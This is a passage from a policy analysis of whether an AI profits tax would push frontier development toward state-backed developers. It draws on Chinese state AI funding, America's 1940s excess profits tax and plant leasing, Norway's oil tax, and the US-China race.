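| The whole national AI fund | $8.2 billion | 4 days |
| All money raised by DeepSeek in 2026 | about $23 billion | 12 days |
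| All three phases of the Big Fund | $98 billion | 7 weeks |

Guidance funds look larger. If they had spent all of their 7.7 trillion yuan evenly over two decades, with a quarter going to AI, their AI spending would have been about $14 billion a year. That is still only 2% of the American figure, and it includes money for many companies unrelated to frontier models.

The comparison is rough. American companies receive tax relief on their spending, so some of the $700 billion is indirectly public money. Chinese tax breaks, vouchers and cheap power would add to China's total, but no published figure covers them all. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also spend heavily on their own data centres. The same amount of support may also buy more in China, where engineers and construction cost less.

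More money might not help Chinese developers much. An analyst quoted by Outlook Business says DeepSeek has no reason to match American computing budgets while it cannot buy the best American chips. Wang thinks a shortage of customers is the bigger problem, because China already has more AI companies than its market can support. If either is right, extra capital from Beijing would speed up frontier development less than the same amount would in the United States, where developers can buy the chips and have customers waiting.

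## What happened when America taxed war profits and paid for war production?

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States taxed profits above a normal level at rates of up to 95%, and its arms industry still grew very quickly. But the government paid for most of the new factories. The war is therefore good evidence that production can grow quickly under a very heavy tax, but not that private investors will fund the growth.

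### Why companies held back in 1940

In May 1940, as German armies overran western Europe, President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft. In June, Congress provided $400 million for the first 4,000. Seven weeks later, the Secretary of War testified that the government had signed contracts for only 33 of them, according to Allen's *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (1944), an internal history by the War Production Board, which oversaw wartime industry.

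Companies feared that peace would leave them with arms factories nobody needed, and the tax rules increased the potential loss. Suppose a factory cost $10 million and could last 20 years, but the orders stopped after five. The company would have deducted $2.5 million from its wartime profits and would still have $7.5 million to deduct, with little profit left to deduct it from. It could deduct the rest at once only by permanently abandoning the factory. Companies wanted to deduct the whole cost while profits were high and keep the factory in case it proved useful.

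The law also limited contractors' profits. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 capped them at 10% of the contract price on naval ships and aircraft. In June 1940 Congress lowered the cap to 8% for naval ships and military aircraft, according to the *Joint Statement by the War, Navy and Treasury Departments* (1943).

### One bargain in three parts

On 1 July Roosevelt asked Congress for an excess profits tax, a tax on profit above a company's normal level. Two days later, lawyers for the National Defense Advisory Commission, which was organising rearmament, proposed letting companies write off the cost of new defence plants over four years. The Commission wanted Congress to pass the write-off first, because the tax was controversial and would take longer. Congressional leaders refused to clear one without seeing the other. On 10 July Roosevelt told reporters that the tax, the write-off and a suspension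 of the old profit caps belonged together.

The tax committees of both houses held joint hearings on all three from 9 to 14 August. Members of the Commission wanted the caps lifted and the write-off passed, and argued that private capital needed special inducements. On 10 August Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked John Sullivan of the Treasury about the theory behind the write-off. Sullivan confirmed that it assumed companies would have no use for the new plants after the emergency.

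That assumption was generous. Schmidt and Young judged in *Financing Tendencies, World War II* (1943) that well over half of the new war plant was in industries that might use it in peacetime.

Companies got the write-off and escaped the caps, and in return Congress got a tax on the profits that might follow. The final law lifted the caps only for companies subject to the new tax.

People disagreed about whether companies were withholding investment. A Washington Post editorial from 6 August, reprinted in a Tax Foundation collection (1940), called it an "open secret" that manufacturers' reluctance to build was holding up military contracts. The National Association of Manufacturers accepted an excess profits tax but did not want the write-off to wait for it. Edward Stettinius, one of the seven commissioners, said in July that makers of light armour plate would not start work until the government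 settled the question.

But the government also caused delays. Allen points out that officials had to make high-level decisions before anyone could plan production, and that the contract forms were new. Nobody knew how long the emergency would last. A quick Federal Reserve survey found about $3 billion available to lend for emergency plants, so a lack of money was not the main problem.

Companies got most of what they had asked for in the bargain, but Allen reports that the terms for privately owned plants led to little private spending. In industries converting to munitions, privately financed expansion fell. This suggests that taxes were only part of the problem. A faster deduction helped a company that expected profits, but it did not guarantee demand for the factory's output in 1946.

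Congress passed the Second Revenue Act of 1940 along those lines, and Roosevelt signed it on 8 October. The act let companies write off certified plants over five years, or less if the emergency ended sooner.

The government also had to avoid paying for the same plant twice, once through the contract price and again through other support. An early Senate draft would have barred companies from altering a written-off plant without permission. If the military refused permission, it would have had to buy the plant, possibly for as little as $1. The Commission warned that hardly anyone would invest on those terms.

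Congress instead made companies obtain a certificate for each government contract, stating either that the government had not paid for the plant or that the contract protected the government's interest. By May 1941 companies had filed applications covering 20,441 contracts, and officials were complaining about the delay. Congress repealed the requirement in February 1942, retroactively to the day it began.

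### How the tax worked

To tax excess profit, Congress first had to define normal profit. The August draft let established companies choose between two definitions. One was the company's average profit from 1936 to 1939, plus $5,000. The other was its invested capital multiplied by its average rate of return in those years. That rate could be no higher than 10%, and no lower than 6% on the first $500,000 of capital and 4% on the rest.

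Companies too new to have profits from those years would be allowed 10% on the first $500,000 of capital and 9% above that. An old steel company with $10 million of capital and no profits in the 1930s could earn $410,000 before the tax began, while a new competitor of the same size could earn $905,000. Congress changed the details, but the final law kept the choice between past earnings and invested capital.

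Both measures had critics. A newspaper column in the Tax Foundation's collection noted that using past earnings penalised steel companies, which had just had bad years, while using a fixed return on capital penalised carmakers, which normally earned high returns in a risky business. Another writer objected that invested capital left out the value of a good reputation built over many years. An AI developer could face both problems if it lost money in the base years and much of its value is in research that its accounts do not record as capital.

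In the same collection, Willard Arant of the National Economy League made the standard case for taxing rent, but warned that companies might hold back if they thought the exemptions were too low and the rates too high.

The rates soon rose:

- 1940: 25% to 50%, depending on the amount of excess profit.
- 1941: 35% to 60%.
- 1942: a flat 90%.
- 1944: 95%, under an act that became law that February.

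Congress repealed the tax in November 1945.

From 1942, large companies paid a 40% tax on their normal profits and, instead of that tax, an excess profits tax on anything above them. A company's total tax could not exceed 80% of its income, and the government promised to refund 10% of the excess profits tax after the war. Companies that were paying off debt could sometimes claim that 10% immediately as a credit.

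The table shows what a company kept from another $100 of excess profit.

| Tax on the next $100 | Kept at once | Returned after the war | Kept in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $9 | $19 |
| 95% | $5 | $9.50 | $14.50 |
| 80%, for a company at the cap | $20 | $8 | $28 |

At the 90% rate, the cap helped only companies whose excess profit was more than four times their normal profit. A small manufacturer whose orders had multiplied could reach that level, but a large company that was already profitable rarely would.

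At the 1942 rates, the reference developer would pay $2.4 billion on its $6 billion of normal profit and $8.1 billion on its $9 billion of rent. The total, $10.5 billion, is three and a half times the reference tax bill. The developer would earn a return of 7.5% on its capital, or just under 9% including the refund, which is less than the 10% investors need. So even a tax that Congress aimed at excess profit could discourage investment, because the ordinary tax had risen too.

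### Why high tax rates made write-offs valuable

A deduction of $100 saves a company $40 when the tax rate is 40% and $90 when it is 90%. If the high rate is temporary, a company gains by taking as many deductions as it can before the rate falls.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $100. It would normally deduct $10 of that cost a year for ten years, but under the wartime rules it can deduct $20 a year for five. The table leaves out the post-war refund.

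| Tax rate | Tax saved over ten years | Tax saved with the five-year write-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% throughout | $40 | $40 | none |
| 90% for five years, then 40% | $65 | $90 | $25 more |
| 50% for five years, then 90% | $70 | $50 | $20 less |

The company also gains by saving the tax sooner. If its investors require a 10% annual return, the earlier timing alone is worth about $6 when the tax rate stays at 40% and about $13 when it stays at 90%.

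Expensing leaves a project's return unchanged only if the tax rate stays constant. In the second row, the government pays for $90 of the machine through lower taxes and later takes only 40% of what the machine earns. If the machine still works after the war, the company has a valuable asset that cost it very little.

The lawyers who designed the write-off in July 1940 expected something closer to the third row. Allen quotes their view that taxes would probably keep rising, so many businesses would prefer to spread their deductions over a longer period. Three years later, taxes were so high that companies expected them to fall, which Schmidt and Young call the main reason to use the faster write-off. By then the government had certified more than $5.5 billion of private investment, compared with about $700 million written off under the First World War's tax law.

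In the First World War, companies did not learn how much they could deduct until peacetime, so most of the tax relief came in the early 1920s. The 1940 law gave companies the relief while they were still producing.

### The government pays for the factories

Officials at first expected private money to pay for most of the expansion. By mid-1943 companies and the government had built or started almost $20 billion of new war plant, compared with a book value of about $23 billion for all American manufacturing plant and equipment at the end of 1939. Schmidt and Young estimate that public money, including some from the British government, paid for about 80% of the new plant.

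White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, gives a lower public share for the war as a whole, two-thirds of about $25 billion. Both estimates put public spending at about $16 billion or $17 billion. They differ mainly because White counts about $8 billion of private investment, while the other estimate counts about $4 billion.

During the First World War, the government directly financed only about a tenth of new industrial plant. But White explains that the War Department often included the full cost of a new factory in the price it paid for goods. The supplier earned its profit and also kept a factory the government had paid for.

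The Advisory Commission wanted to avoid repeating this. Its Emergency Plant Facilities contract separated the cost of the factory from the price of the weapons. A company borrowed from a bank to build the factory, and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly instalments. Afterwards the company could keep the factory by paying the government the original cost minus depreciation, or a lower price if it could negotiate one. Otherwise the government could take it over.

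Congress also passed a law that let a company pledge the government's payments to its bank as security. Even so, the government approved only $342 million of plant under these contracts.

The Defense Plant Corporation largely replaced them. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lender, created it in August 1940 to own factories and lease them to manufacturers, in some cases for as little as $1 a year. A company that leased a factory on those terms put no capital into it and so had none to lose if the orders stopped. The government owned the factory but no part of the company, unlike in its recent share purchases.

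The first lease, with the Packard Motor Car Company, was less generous. Packard was to build 800 Rolls-Royce aircraft engines a month, a third of them for the United States and the rest for Britain. The Corporation paid $8 million for its share of the machines, and Britain paid $16 million. Packard owed the Corporation $1,500 in rent for each engine built for the United States and could charge the government nothing else for use of the machines. At full production, the rent would have repaid the $8 million in 20 months.

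Packard could later buy the machines at the higher of two formula prices. After five years at full production, it would have owed $5.6 million, which was the original cost plus 4% interest a year less 10% depreciation a year. By then the Corporation would have recovered its money several times over, partly because the rent was high. But the American government paid for the American engines, so much of that rent was its own money coming back.

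The Defense Plant Corporation succeeded partly because it could adapt its leases to different companies. By November 1942 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation and its subsidiaries, including the Defense Plant Corporation, had financed or agreed to finance 1,337 war plants at a cost of more than $8.3 billion.

From May 1942 the armed services also guaranteed bank loans to contractors against losses from cancelled contracts. By mid-1943 the authorised loans equalled more than a third of all business lending outstanding at insured banks.

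### Costs and losses

Some suppliers worked under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which reimbursed their costs and paid a fee agreed at the start. If a company expected to spend $100 million and agreed to a $6 million fee, the fee stayed at $6 million even if costs rose to $120 million. The company therefore gained nothing by letting costs rise or by reducing them.

A fixed price gave suppliers a reason to cut costs. If a company with a fixed price of $106 million cut its costs from $100 million to $95 million, its profit before tax rose from $6 million to $11 million. But the price was hard to set because nobody knew what it would cost to make new weapons in such quantities. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lichter v. United States* (1948) recounts that the government tried several kinds of contract and profit control and concluded that a fixed initial price still gave the best incentive to produce.

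The excess profits tax weakened that incentive. At a 90% rate, the company would keep only $500,000 of the extra $5 million, before any refund. It would also lose little by wasting money. Another $1 million of advertising would reduce its after-tax profit by only $100,000. In September 1942 the tax authorities reminded companies that they could deduct advertising only if it was ordinary, necessary and reasonable for their business.

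A company could also lose money converting its factories back to civilian work, so the law let it carry a loss back and reclaim tax from an earlier, profitable year. If a company had paid $9 million on $10 million of excess profit and then lost $5 million after the war, it could reclaim $4.5 million, before any adjustment for the refund. The government paid these claims in cash, but only companies that had already paid tax could make them.

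### Taking back excessive profits

The argument about profiteering continued despite the excess profits tax. In March 1942 the House of Representatives voted to cap profit on every war contract at 6%. The War and Navy Departments objected that this would reward some companies too much and others too little. One supplier might have spent years developing a product in its own factory, while another received the machines and the design from the government. A percentage cap could also let a company with higher costs make a bigger profit.

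Congress chose a more flexible system in the Renegotiation Act of April 1942. Once a supplier's real costs were known, officials reviewed its war profits, usually a year at a time, and decided whether any part was excessive. The supplier could repay the excess in cash or accept lower prices on future deliveries. Suppliers with war sales of $100,000 a year or less were exempt.

Officials had no standard formula for deciding how much profit a company could keep. They considered its efficiency, the quality of its work and its prewar profits. They allowed a smaller margin when the company was producing far more than its own capital could support, especially if the government had supplied the factory. A manufacturer leasing a public plant for $1 a year could therefore expect to keep less profit per dollar of sales than one that had built its own.

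Congress still needed renegotiation alongside a 90% tax because the two dealt with different problems. The War, Navy and Treasury Departments and the Maritime Commission argued that a heavy tax encouraged companies to run up costs. A profit review under renegotiation could reward a supplier for reducing costs. But officials had to recognise the saving, and a supplier might fear that they would treat its extra profit as excessive.

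The law prevented the government from taking the same profit twice. A company subtracted any tax it had already paid on its excessive profit from what it had to repay. Officials also let it keep the benefit of the five-year write-off by counting ordinary depreciation as a cost and excluding the additional deduction from the profit they could reclaim.

Three disputes that reached the Supreme Court show how much the tax credit mattered:

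| Supplier | Profit judged excessive | Credit for tax | Still owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichter, a builder | $70,000 | $42,981 | $27,019 |
| Pownall, a maker of precision parts | $628,373 | $514,664 | $113,709 |
| Alexander, a wool processor | $67,500 | $51,617 | $15,883 |

The government judged about $766,000 of these suppliers' combined profits to be excessive. Income and excess profits taxes would have taken about four-fifths of that anyway, so renegotiation brought in only about $157,000 more. Because these suppliers went to court while most others settled, their results may not be typical. But they show why a total for renegotiation can be misleading if it includes the tax credits.

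Even without renegotiation, the owners could have kept little of this profit, because taxes took 61% from Lichter, 76% from Alexander and 82% from Pownall.

The tax and renegotiation systems were not fully coordinated. A company that lost money after the war could reclaim some of its wartime tax, but could not reopen a renegotiation agreement. If the emergency ended early and a company became entitled to faster write-offs, its tax for past years would fall, but officials had no authority to return profits it had already repaid through renegotiation.

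The three suppliers argued that Congress had given officials too much power without defining "excessive". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that a government able to conscript soldiers could also limit war profits. But it acknowledged that such large powers were open to "gross abuse".

### Output, waste and large companies

War production made up about a tenth of national output in 1941 and a third in 1942, and Schmidt and Young expected at least half in 1943. Raising the tax's top rate from 50% to 90% over the same period clearly did not prevent this growth. But companies did not need a high return to accept a leased factory and a steady customer. Results were much weaker where they had to risk their own money.

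White, an economic historian who interviewed many of the officials involved, considered the Defense Plant Corporation's lease a success. The armed services used similar leases for their own factories. But to get goods quickly, the government bought from almost any supplier that could produce them, and some new suppliers had twice the costs of the original manufacturer.

Many of the factories were also hard to sell. By September 1947 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation had handed over industrial property valued at $4.6 billion for disposal, most of it from the Defense Plant Corporation, but the disposal agency had sold property valued at only $1.6 billion. Companies that hesitated in 1940 had been right to worry about the plants' peacetime value.

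Schmidt and Young found that large companies' sales grew faster than those of small and medium-sized companies, except for small producers of essentials such as aircraft and machine tools. The same had happened in the First World War, so the new tax and leases were probably not the main cause. But leases like Packard's may have strengthened big suppliers, because the company running a factory had an option to buy it. The government set up the Smaller War Plants Corporation, which backed bank loans to small producers of up to $25,000, far less than Packard's $8 million of leased machines.

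### How far the comparison goes

If the government owned half of the reference developer's capital and charged almost no rent for it under a wartime lease, that alone would offset the developer's $3 billion tax bill. If that half were chips that lost a fifth of their purchase price each year, the government would also bear $6 billion a year in depreciation.

During the war, though, the government bought most of what such factories produced, so it could recover the benefit through lower prices. Packard could not charge the government for machines that the government already owned. A frontier developer sells mainly to private customers, so it could keep the savings unless the lease required it to share them.

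Wartime controls also left companies with fewer alternatives. Rationing and shortages of materials restricted civilian production, so a manufacturer that disliked the tax on arms could not easily switch to making refrigerators. The excess profits tax covered every industry, which gave manufacturers even less reason to switch. A tax on AI alone would leave investors free to put their money into other businesses or into AI abroad.

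The government also knew roughly what it wanted to buy. Packard was making an engine that already worked, though it was hard to mass-produce. A frontier AI developer may spend billions of dollars on a model without knowing what it will be able to do. Comparing the cost of two engines is much easier than deciding how much profit a developer should earn on one successful model after several failures.

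Finally, companies expected the war to end at some unknown date, bringing lower taxes, refunds and civilian customers. The faster write-off was valuable largely because of those expectations. A permanent tax on AI profits would offer no such prospect, so investors would need support that lasted as long as the tax, and would have to trust each new Congress to keep paying for it.

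## Would a tax move AI development towards state-backed developers?

A tax on AI could move development towards state-backed developers in at least five ways. A well-designed tax on economic rent would trigger few of these, while a levy on revenue or chips would trigger more. Even with such a levy, the shift would probably stay small unless a government chose to pay for it.

| Route | What has to be true | What would confirm it |
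|---|---|---|
| Private developers cancel marginal projects | The tax falls on the normal return | Taxed developers order fewer chips than similar untaxed ones |
| State capital replaces private capital | A government fund accepts a lower return than private investors | Government funds supply more of each funding round, at prices private investors would not pay |
| Developers short of cash accept government terms | The tax falls due when the developer cannot borrow or sell shares | A developer accepts conditions it had earlier refused |
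| Untaxed foreign developers gain customers | Customers can switch, and the foreign developers are state-backed | Foreign models gain more customers in the taxing country than elsewhere |
| The tax pays for a public AI project | Congress spends the money on training models | Congress funds a public frontier model |

### How many projects would developers cancel?

If the government sets the normal return correctly and the reference developer has other profits, neither a one-third tax on rent nor a 20% profit tax with expensing gives the developer a reason to cancel a project. Based on the Congressional Research Service's estimates, the profit tax without expensing would cut the developer's investment by 2.5% to 7.5% in the long run.

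A 5% levy on revenue discourages investment more. Suppose the next $100 of chips has yearly costs of $75, including $20 of depreciation, in line with the developer's existing chips. Without the levy, revenue of $85 is just enough to give investors their 10% return. With it, the developer needs about $89.50, so the chips have to earn $34.50 before depreciation, 15% more than the original $30. A 15% levy on the $20 billion of chips that the developer buys each year would have much the same effect and raise the same $3 billion. Either levy would reduce investment by about 4.5% to 13.5%.

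Even the largest of these cuts would hardly shift AI development towards state-backed developers. If they account for 10% of frontier investment and private developers cut theirs by 13.5%, the state-backed share rises to 11.4%.

In a race, how long a developer is delayed may matter more than the percentage by which its spending falls. Suppose frontier spending grows by 50% a year. A developer that always spends 13.5% less than it otherwise would reaches each level of spending about four months late, and this delay stays the same from year to year.

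| Tax in the reference case | Long-run fall in investment | Delay, if spending grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of rent | none | none |
| 20% of profit, with expensing | none | none |
| 20% of profit, without expensing | 2.5% to 7.5% | 0.7 to 2.3 months |
| 5% of revenue, or 15% on new chips | 4.5% to 13.5% | 1.4 to 4.3 months |

These delays are rough because they rest on estimates from ordinary business investment and assume that a developer that reaches a given level of spending four months late also builds the corresponding model four months late. If better models help developers build the next ones faster, the delay could grow over time.

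### State money in place of private money

A government fund could pay for the projects that private investors drop. Under the 20% profit tax without expensing, a project that earned 10% before the tax would return 8%, and a fund that accepts 8% would still back it. Without the fund, the tax would reduce the reference developer's $60 billion of capital by $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Accepting a return two percentage points lower on the capital it replaced would cost the fund at most $90 million a year, which any large Gulf fund could afford.

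But the fund would then have supplied at most 7.5% of the developer's capital, too little to make the developer state-backed. Private investors would have no reason to sell the rest, because the company as a whole would still return 20% after tax, twice what they need. The state could take over a much larger share only if private investors left for some other reason. This happened in China, where state capital filled part of the gap after foreign investors were driven away for legal and political reasons.

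A developer that runs short of cash has less bargaining power. For example, a young developer with revenue of $20 billion and an operating loss of $1 billion would owe nothing under a tax on profit or rent, but a 5% levy on revenue would cost it $1 billion and double its loss. If investors were nervous that year, a government that supplied the $1 billion could ask for a board seat or first use of new models in return.

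A tax would probably move AI development towards state-backed developers only if AI investment also slumped. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because nearly all of its money came from private customers and investors, and in a normal year a privately funded developer like that could easily raise another billion dollars.

### What would the government do with the revenue?

Five developers like the one in the reference case would together pay $15 billion a year in tax. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $17.8 billion, so the revenue could cover about five-sixths of that amount. This route could therefore create the largest state-backed developer of the five, and it works equally well with a rent tax that doesn't deter any private project.

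This route also shows the least sign of a plan. Representative Casar's bill would pay for a jobs agency, and Senator Sanders's fund would pay dividends to the public. Faivre and Cen describe a third proposal, from Senator Mark Kelly, for a fund that would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Faivre and Cen argue for spending some AI tax revenue on the officials who monitor and audit AI, which might make development more cautious.

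They also warn that revenue may not go where the tax's sponsors intended unless the law reserves it for that purpose. A later Congress that feared China could decide to spend unreserved money on a national AI project. But Congress could also borrow for such a project without an AI tax, so the tax would make the project easier to fund but would not be the reason for it.

### What moves when taxes rise?

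Companies can respond to a tax by doing less, moving their work, or reporting their profits elsewhere. Only the first two affect who develops AI.

If the reference developer sold the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then paid the subsidiary $5 billion a year to use them, its profit at home would fall from $15 billion to $10 billion. A 20% tax on that profit would raise $2 billion instead of $3 billion. The real saving would be smaller because American law also taxes some foreign profits. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) predicts that frontier developers will avoid tax in this way because much of their property is intangible. The developer's engineers and chips would stay where they were, but a government that saw reported profits fall might think it was losing its AI industry rather than just tax revenue.

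*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinationals shift 36% of the profits they earn outside their home countries into tax havens. It bases this on evidence that foreign-owned companies in havens reported far more profit per dollar of wages than local ones did.

Research also moves, at least over short distances. Daniel Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) examined changes in American states' research tax credits. When the cost of research in a state fell by 1%, companies did about 2.5% more research there in the long run. But when the cost fell by 1% in competing states, research in the first state fell by about the same amount, so nearly all of the extra research had come from elsewhere in the country.

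*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022), by Ufuk Akcigit, John Grigsby and colleagues, matched American patents with state and federal taxes over most of the century. Higher taxes on companies and on personal income reduced the number of patents in a state, but not their average quality. Inventors and companies moving between states explained only part of the fall. So when taxes rise, some research probably moves elsewhere and some is never done.

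The best evidence on whether taxes make people move between countries concerns income tax. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva followed the top 1% of inventors in eight rich countries from 1977. When inventors could keep 1% more of their income after tax, the number of foreign top inventors in a country rose by about 1%, while the number of its own top inventors living there rose by only 0.03%.

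A tax on AI companies could reduce researchers' pay by lowering the value of their shares. If half of a researcher's pay is in shares, and a permanent 20% profit tax cuts their value by a fifth, her pay falls by a tenth. If the study's estimates for inventors also applied to AI researchers, the country would keep almost all of its own top researchers and lose about a tenth of the foreign ones. That loss would hurt American developers, which employ many foreign researchers. But they could raise salaries to keep people, and a researcher who left would need a better offer elsewhere. The inventors in the study were choosing among rich market economies, so the estimates are weak evidence of how many researchers would move to a state-backed laboratory in China or the Gulf.

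Companies can also build their next data centres elsewhere to avoid a tax. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. If companies respond by building in other states, total AI computing will barely change. A similar national tax would push some construction abroad, and the Gulf, with its state-funded data centres, would be an obvious destination.

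### Norway's 78% tax

Norway has taxed oil profits at 78% since 1992, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Norway upstream fiscal summary*. A company with $100 of profit pays $22 in ordinary tax, then $56 in special tax, which is 71.8% of the remaining $78. Private companies still invest there, alongside a state-controlled company.

Norway designed the tax to fall on rent. According to Norwegian Petroleum, the aim is that every project that is profitable before tax stays profitable after it. Companies can deduct the cost of a failed search from the income of a field elsewhere on the Norwegian shelf. They receive cash refunds for losses the following year.

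Even a one-year wait matters to small companies. The Norwegian government's *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system*, which set out the present rules, acknowledged that some exploration companies might have less cash in the short term because they would have to earn taxable income before they could use the last 6.2 percentage points of their relief.

Oil companies invested 273 billion kroner (almost $29 billion) in Norway in 2025, 8.7% more than the year before, according to Statistics Norway's *Growth in petroleum investment in 2025*. By November 2026, they expected to invest 266 billion in 2026 and 237 billion in 2027 (Solsvik, *Norway's Oil and Gas Spending Outlook Shifts Toward 2027*). These totals include state spending, so they overstate private investment.

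Extra tax relief also contributed to the rise in investment, which grew by 17% in 2023 and 22% in 2024. Statistics Norway links the boom closely to the generous terms that parliament offered in 2020 for projects submitted by the end of 2022. Companies hurried to submit plans before the deadline. A high tax rate with full deductions evidently did not stop them investing, but more generous deductions still changed what they built or when.

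The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, the largest oil and gas company in the country, and holds direct stakes in many fields, where it pays its share of the costs like any other partner. Norskpetroleum's *The government's revenues* estimates that the state received 656 billion kroner from oil and gas in 2025, about two-fifths of it from these holdings and most of the rest from tax. But the state acquired its field stakes when it awarded licences, under a system that began in 1985, and before that it held stakes through its oil company, so its role did not arise because the 78% tax rate drove private owners out.

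According to Norskpetroleum, 23 companies, including Shell, ConocoPhillips and TotalEnergies, were active on the Norwegian shelf at the end of 2025. Equinor had an interest in 332 licences and the private company Aker BP in 191.

There had been 57 companies in 2013. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Development in the player landscape* attributes the decline to the 2014 collapse in oil prices, ageing fields and a series of mergers. The tax rate was 78% both when companies were arriving and when they were leaving, so it can't by itself explain either change. Refunds for exploration costs, which began in the early 2000s, helped attract newcomers, as did rising oil prices and easier entry.

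Still, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate finds that Norwegian-based companies, chiefly Equinor, Aker BP and Vår Energi, now dominate new projects. It worries that this reduces the variety of ideas about where to look for oil. Of the three, the Norwegian state controls only Equinor, but Norway is a weak example for the claim that a heavy tax doesn't change which companies operate in an industry.

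Britain shows that companies respond to more than the tax rate. British producers also face a 78% rate, according to LSE's *Institute responds to potential premature removal of Energy Profits Levy*. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Oil and gas revenues* says they can deduct nearly all investment in full in the first year under the main tax on oil profits. Yet they complain much more than Norway's companies. The trade group Offshore Energies UK claims that keeping the windfall levy will cost £50 billion of investment, JPT's *UK Government Keeps Oil and Gas Windfall Tax Until 2030* reports. The group has an interest in a high number, and Britain's fields are old. But Norway's rate has stayed the same for more than thirty years, while Britain's has climbed from 40% since early 2022. A company that deducts its costs at 40% and pays 78% on the proceeds has good reason to complain.

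### Why AI is not oil

A company that gives up a Norwegian oil field has to leave the oil behind. The company that buys its licence produces the same oil and pays the same tax. But an AI developer can train its next model in another country, if it can get enough chips and power there.

AI profits also differ from oil profits in their source. Norway's oil companies had to find the oil but not invent it. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI* lists land, radio spectrum and unique datasets among the fixed assets whose rents a government can tax heavily. A developer with an unusually good dataset or a rare grid connection earns some rent of this kind, but much of its profit may be the reward for earlier research. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution* summarises work by Anton Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz in which open competition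 to innovate reduces innovators' expected rents to zero. The winner's profit then only makes up for everyone else's losses, as with the five start-ups, so a 78% tax would stop the research unless it came with refunds like Norway's.

Oil profits are also harder to hide than AI profits. When a company sells Norwegian oil to its own subsidiary, an official council can set the price used for tax, based on what independent buyers pay. There is no such price for the right to use an unreleased AI model, so tax officials would have to work out whether $5 billion a year was a reasonable price with little to compare it to.

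Norway's experience is therefore good evidence that a high, stable tax with refunds can coexist with private investment, but much weaker evidence that AI developers would not relocate.

### The case about China

Those who oppose an AI tax because of China may only need to show that it would briefly delay American development. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. At the top of the range above, a levy on revenue or chips would delay American developers by 4.3 months, more than half of that lead.

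The lost months might be hard to recover. If leading models speed up AI research, a developer that falls behind now will have weaker tools for building its next model. It will also have less revenue to spend on chips. Chinese developers would not pay the tax on sales outside the United States, and anyone can download many of their models for free. A few billion dollars a year from each developer seems too little to justify a lasting loss of technological and military advantage.

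Some critics think the tax would help foreign developers even if it didn't slow anyone's development. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites the commentator Dave Friedman's argument that a tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones. If the reference developer passed on a 5% revenue levy in full, its prices would rise by 5.3%. If it then lost 5% of its customers to foreign rivals, $3 billion of its $60 billion annual revenue would be at risk. A tax on rent, by contrast, gives the developer no reason to raise prices, because the most profitable price stays the same.

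This is a serious argument against a large levy on revenue or chips, but a weak one against a rent tax, which is expected to cause almost no delay. Also, the argument is about Chinese developers, whereas the claim here is about state-backed ones. DeepSeek raised about four-fifths of its 2026 funding from private investors, so a customer who switches from OpenAI to DeepSeek has moved to a foreign developer but not clearly to a state-backed one.

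The most direct reply is that Washington limits chip sales. DeepSeek cannot buy the best American chips, and a tax on its American rivals would not change that. If American developers ordered fewer chips, the rest would go to others who could legally buy them. Some might go to the Gulf, where Washington approves each large sale. Washington could therefore prevent much of the shift towards state-backed developers, but only while it kept and enforced its export rules.

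American companies also spend far more. If the largest ones cut the roughly $700 billion they planned to spend on data centres in 2026 by 13.5%, they would still spend about $605 billion, about 26 times what DeepSeek raised that year. Higher spending doesn't guarantee a large lead, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets. But if so much extra money has produced a lead of only seven months, a 13.5% cut should set American companies back by less time than the table suggests.

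Congress could also tax AI where customers use it. An American customer would then pay the same tax on a Chinese model as on an American one, and American developers would owe nothing on their sales abroad. Faivre and Cen note that consumption is harder to relocate than computing. Because every seller would face the tax, developers could pass more of it on to customers without losing them to rivals.

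Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens that applies only to final users. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts and report the tax due. If they could not verify a count, they would use a standard amount for that type of model, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for this tax and high for a tax on corporate profits or on computation, but these ratings are their own judgements, and they give no estimates.

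Wossnig's simulation also supports taxing AI where its customers are, at least for countries that import it. In his model, corporate taxes and taxes on computing or tokens mostly miss the profit that leaves the country as licence fees to a foreign owner. A levy on the owner's local sales, or on the fees as they cross the border, reaches that profit. The results depend on illustrative assumptions, and in the model Britain is the customer and the United States or China is the owner. But the United States could use the same kind of levy on a Chinese developer that sold to Americans.

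Downloaded models are the weak point of a tax on token sales. A company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers buys no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues list such self-hosted models among the problems that researchers still have to solve. If Congress taxed paid services but not self-hosted models, it would push some customers towards Chinese models, though DeepSeek would earn nothing directly from those customers.

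## Do state-backed developers race harder?

A state-backed developer would probably race harder than a private one if its government set the pace of its research and cared more about beating a rival than about avoiding accidents. At the end of 2026, no government appears to have that much control over a frontier developer. Governments can also slow AI development in ways companies cannot, though so far they have done so only briefly.

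### What "state-backed" can mean

The phrase covers at least five relations between a government and a developer.

| Relation | What the government can do | Closest cases at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government customer | Buy more or less, and set terms for its own use | OpenAI, Google and xAI, which sell to the Pentagon |
| Sovereign fund with a minority stake | Invest again, or sell | MGX and the Qatari fund in Anthropic |
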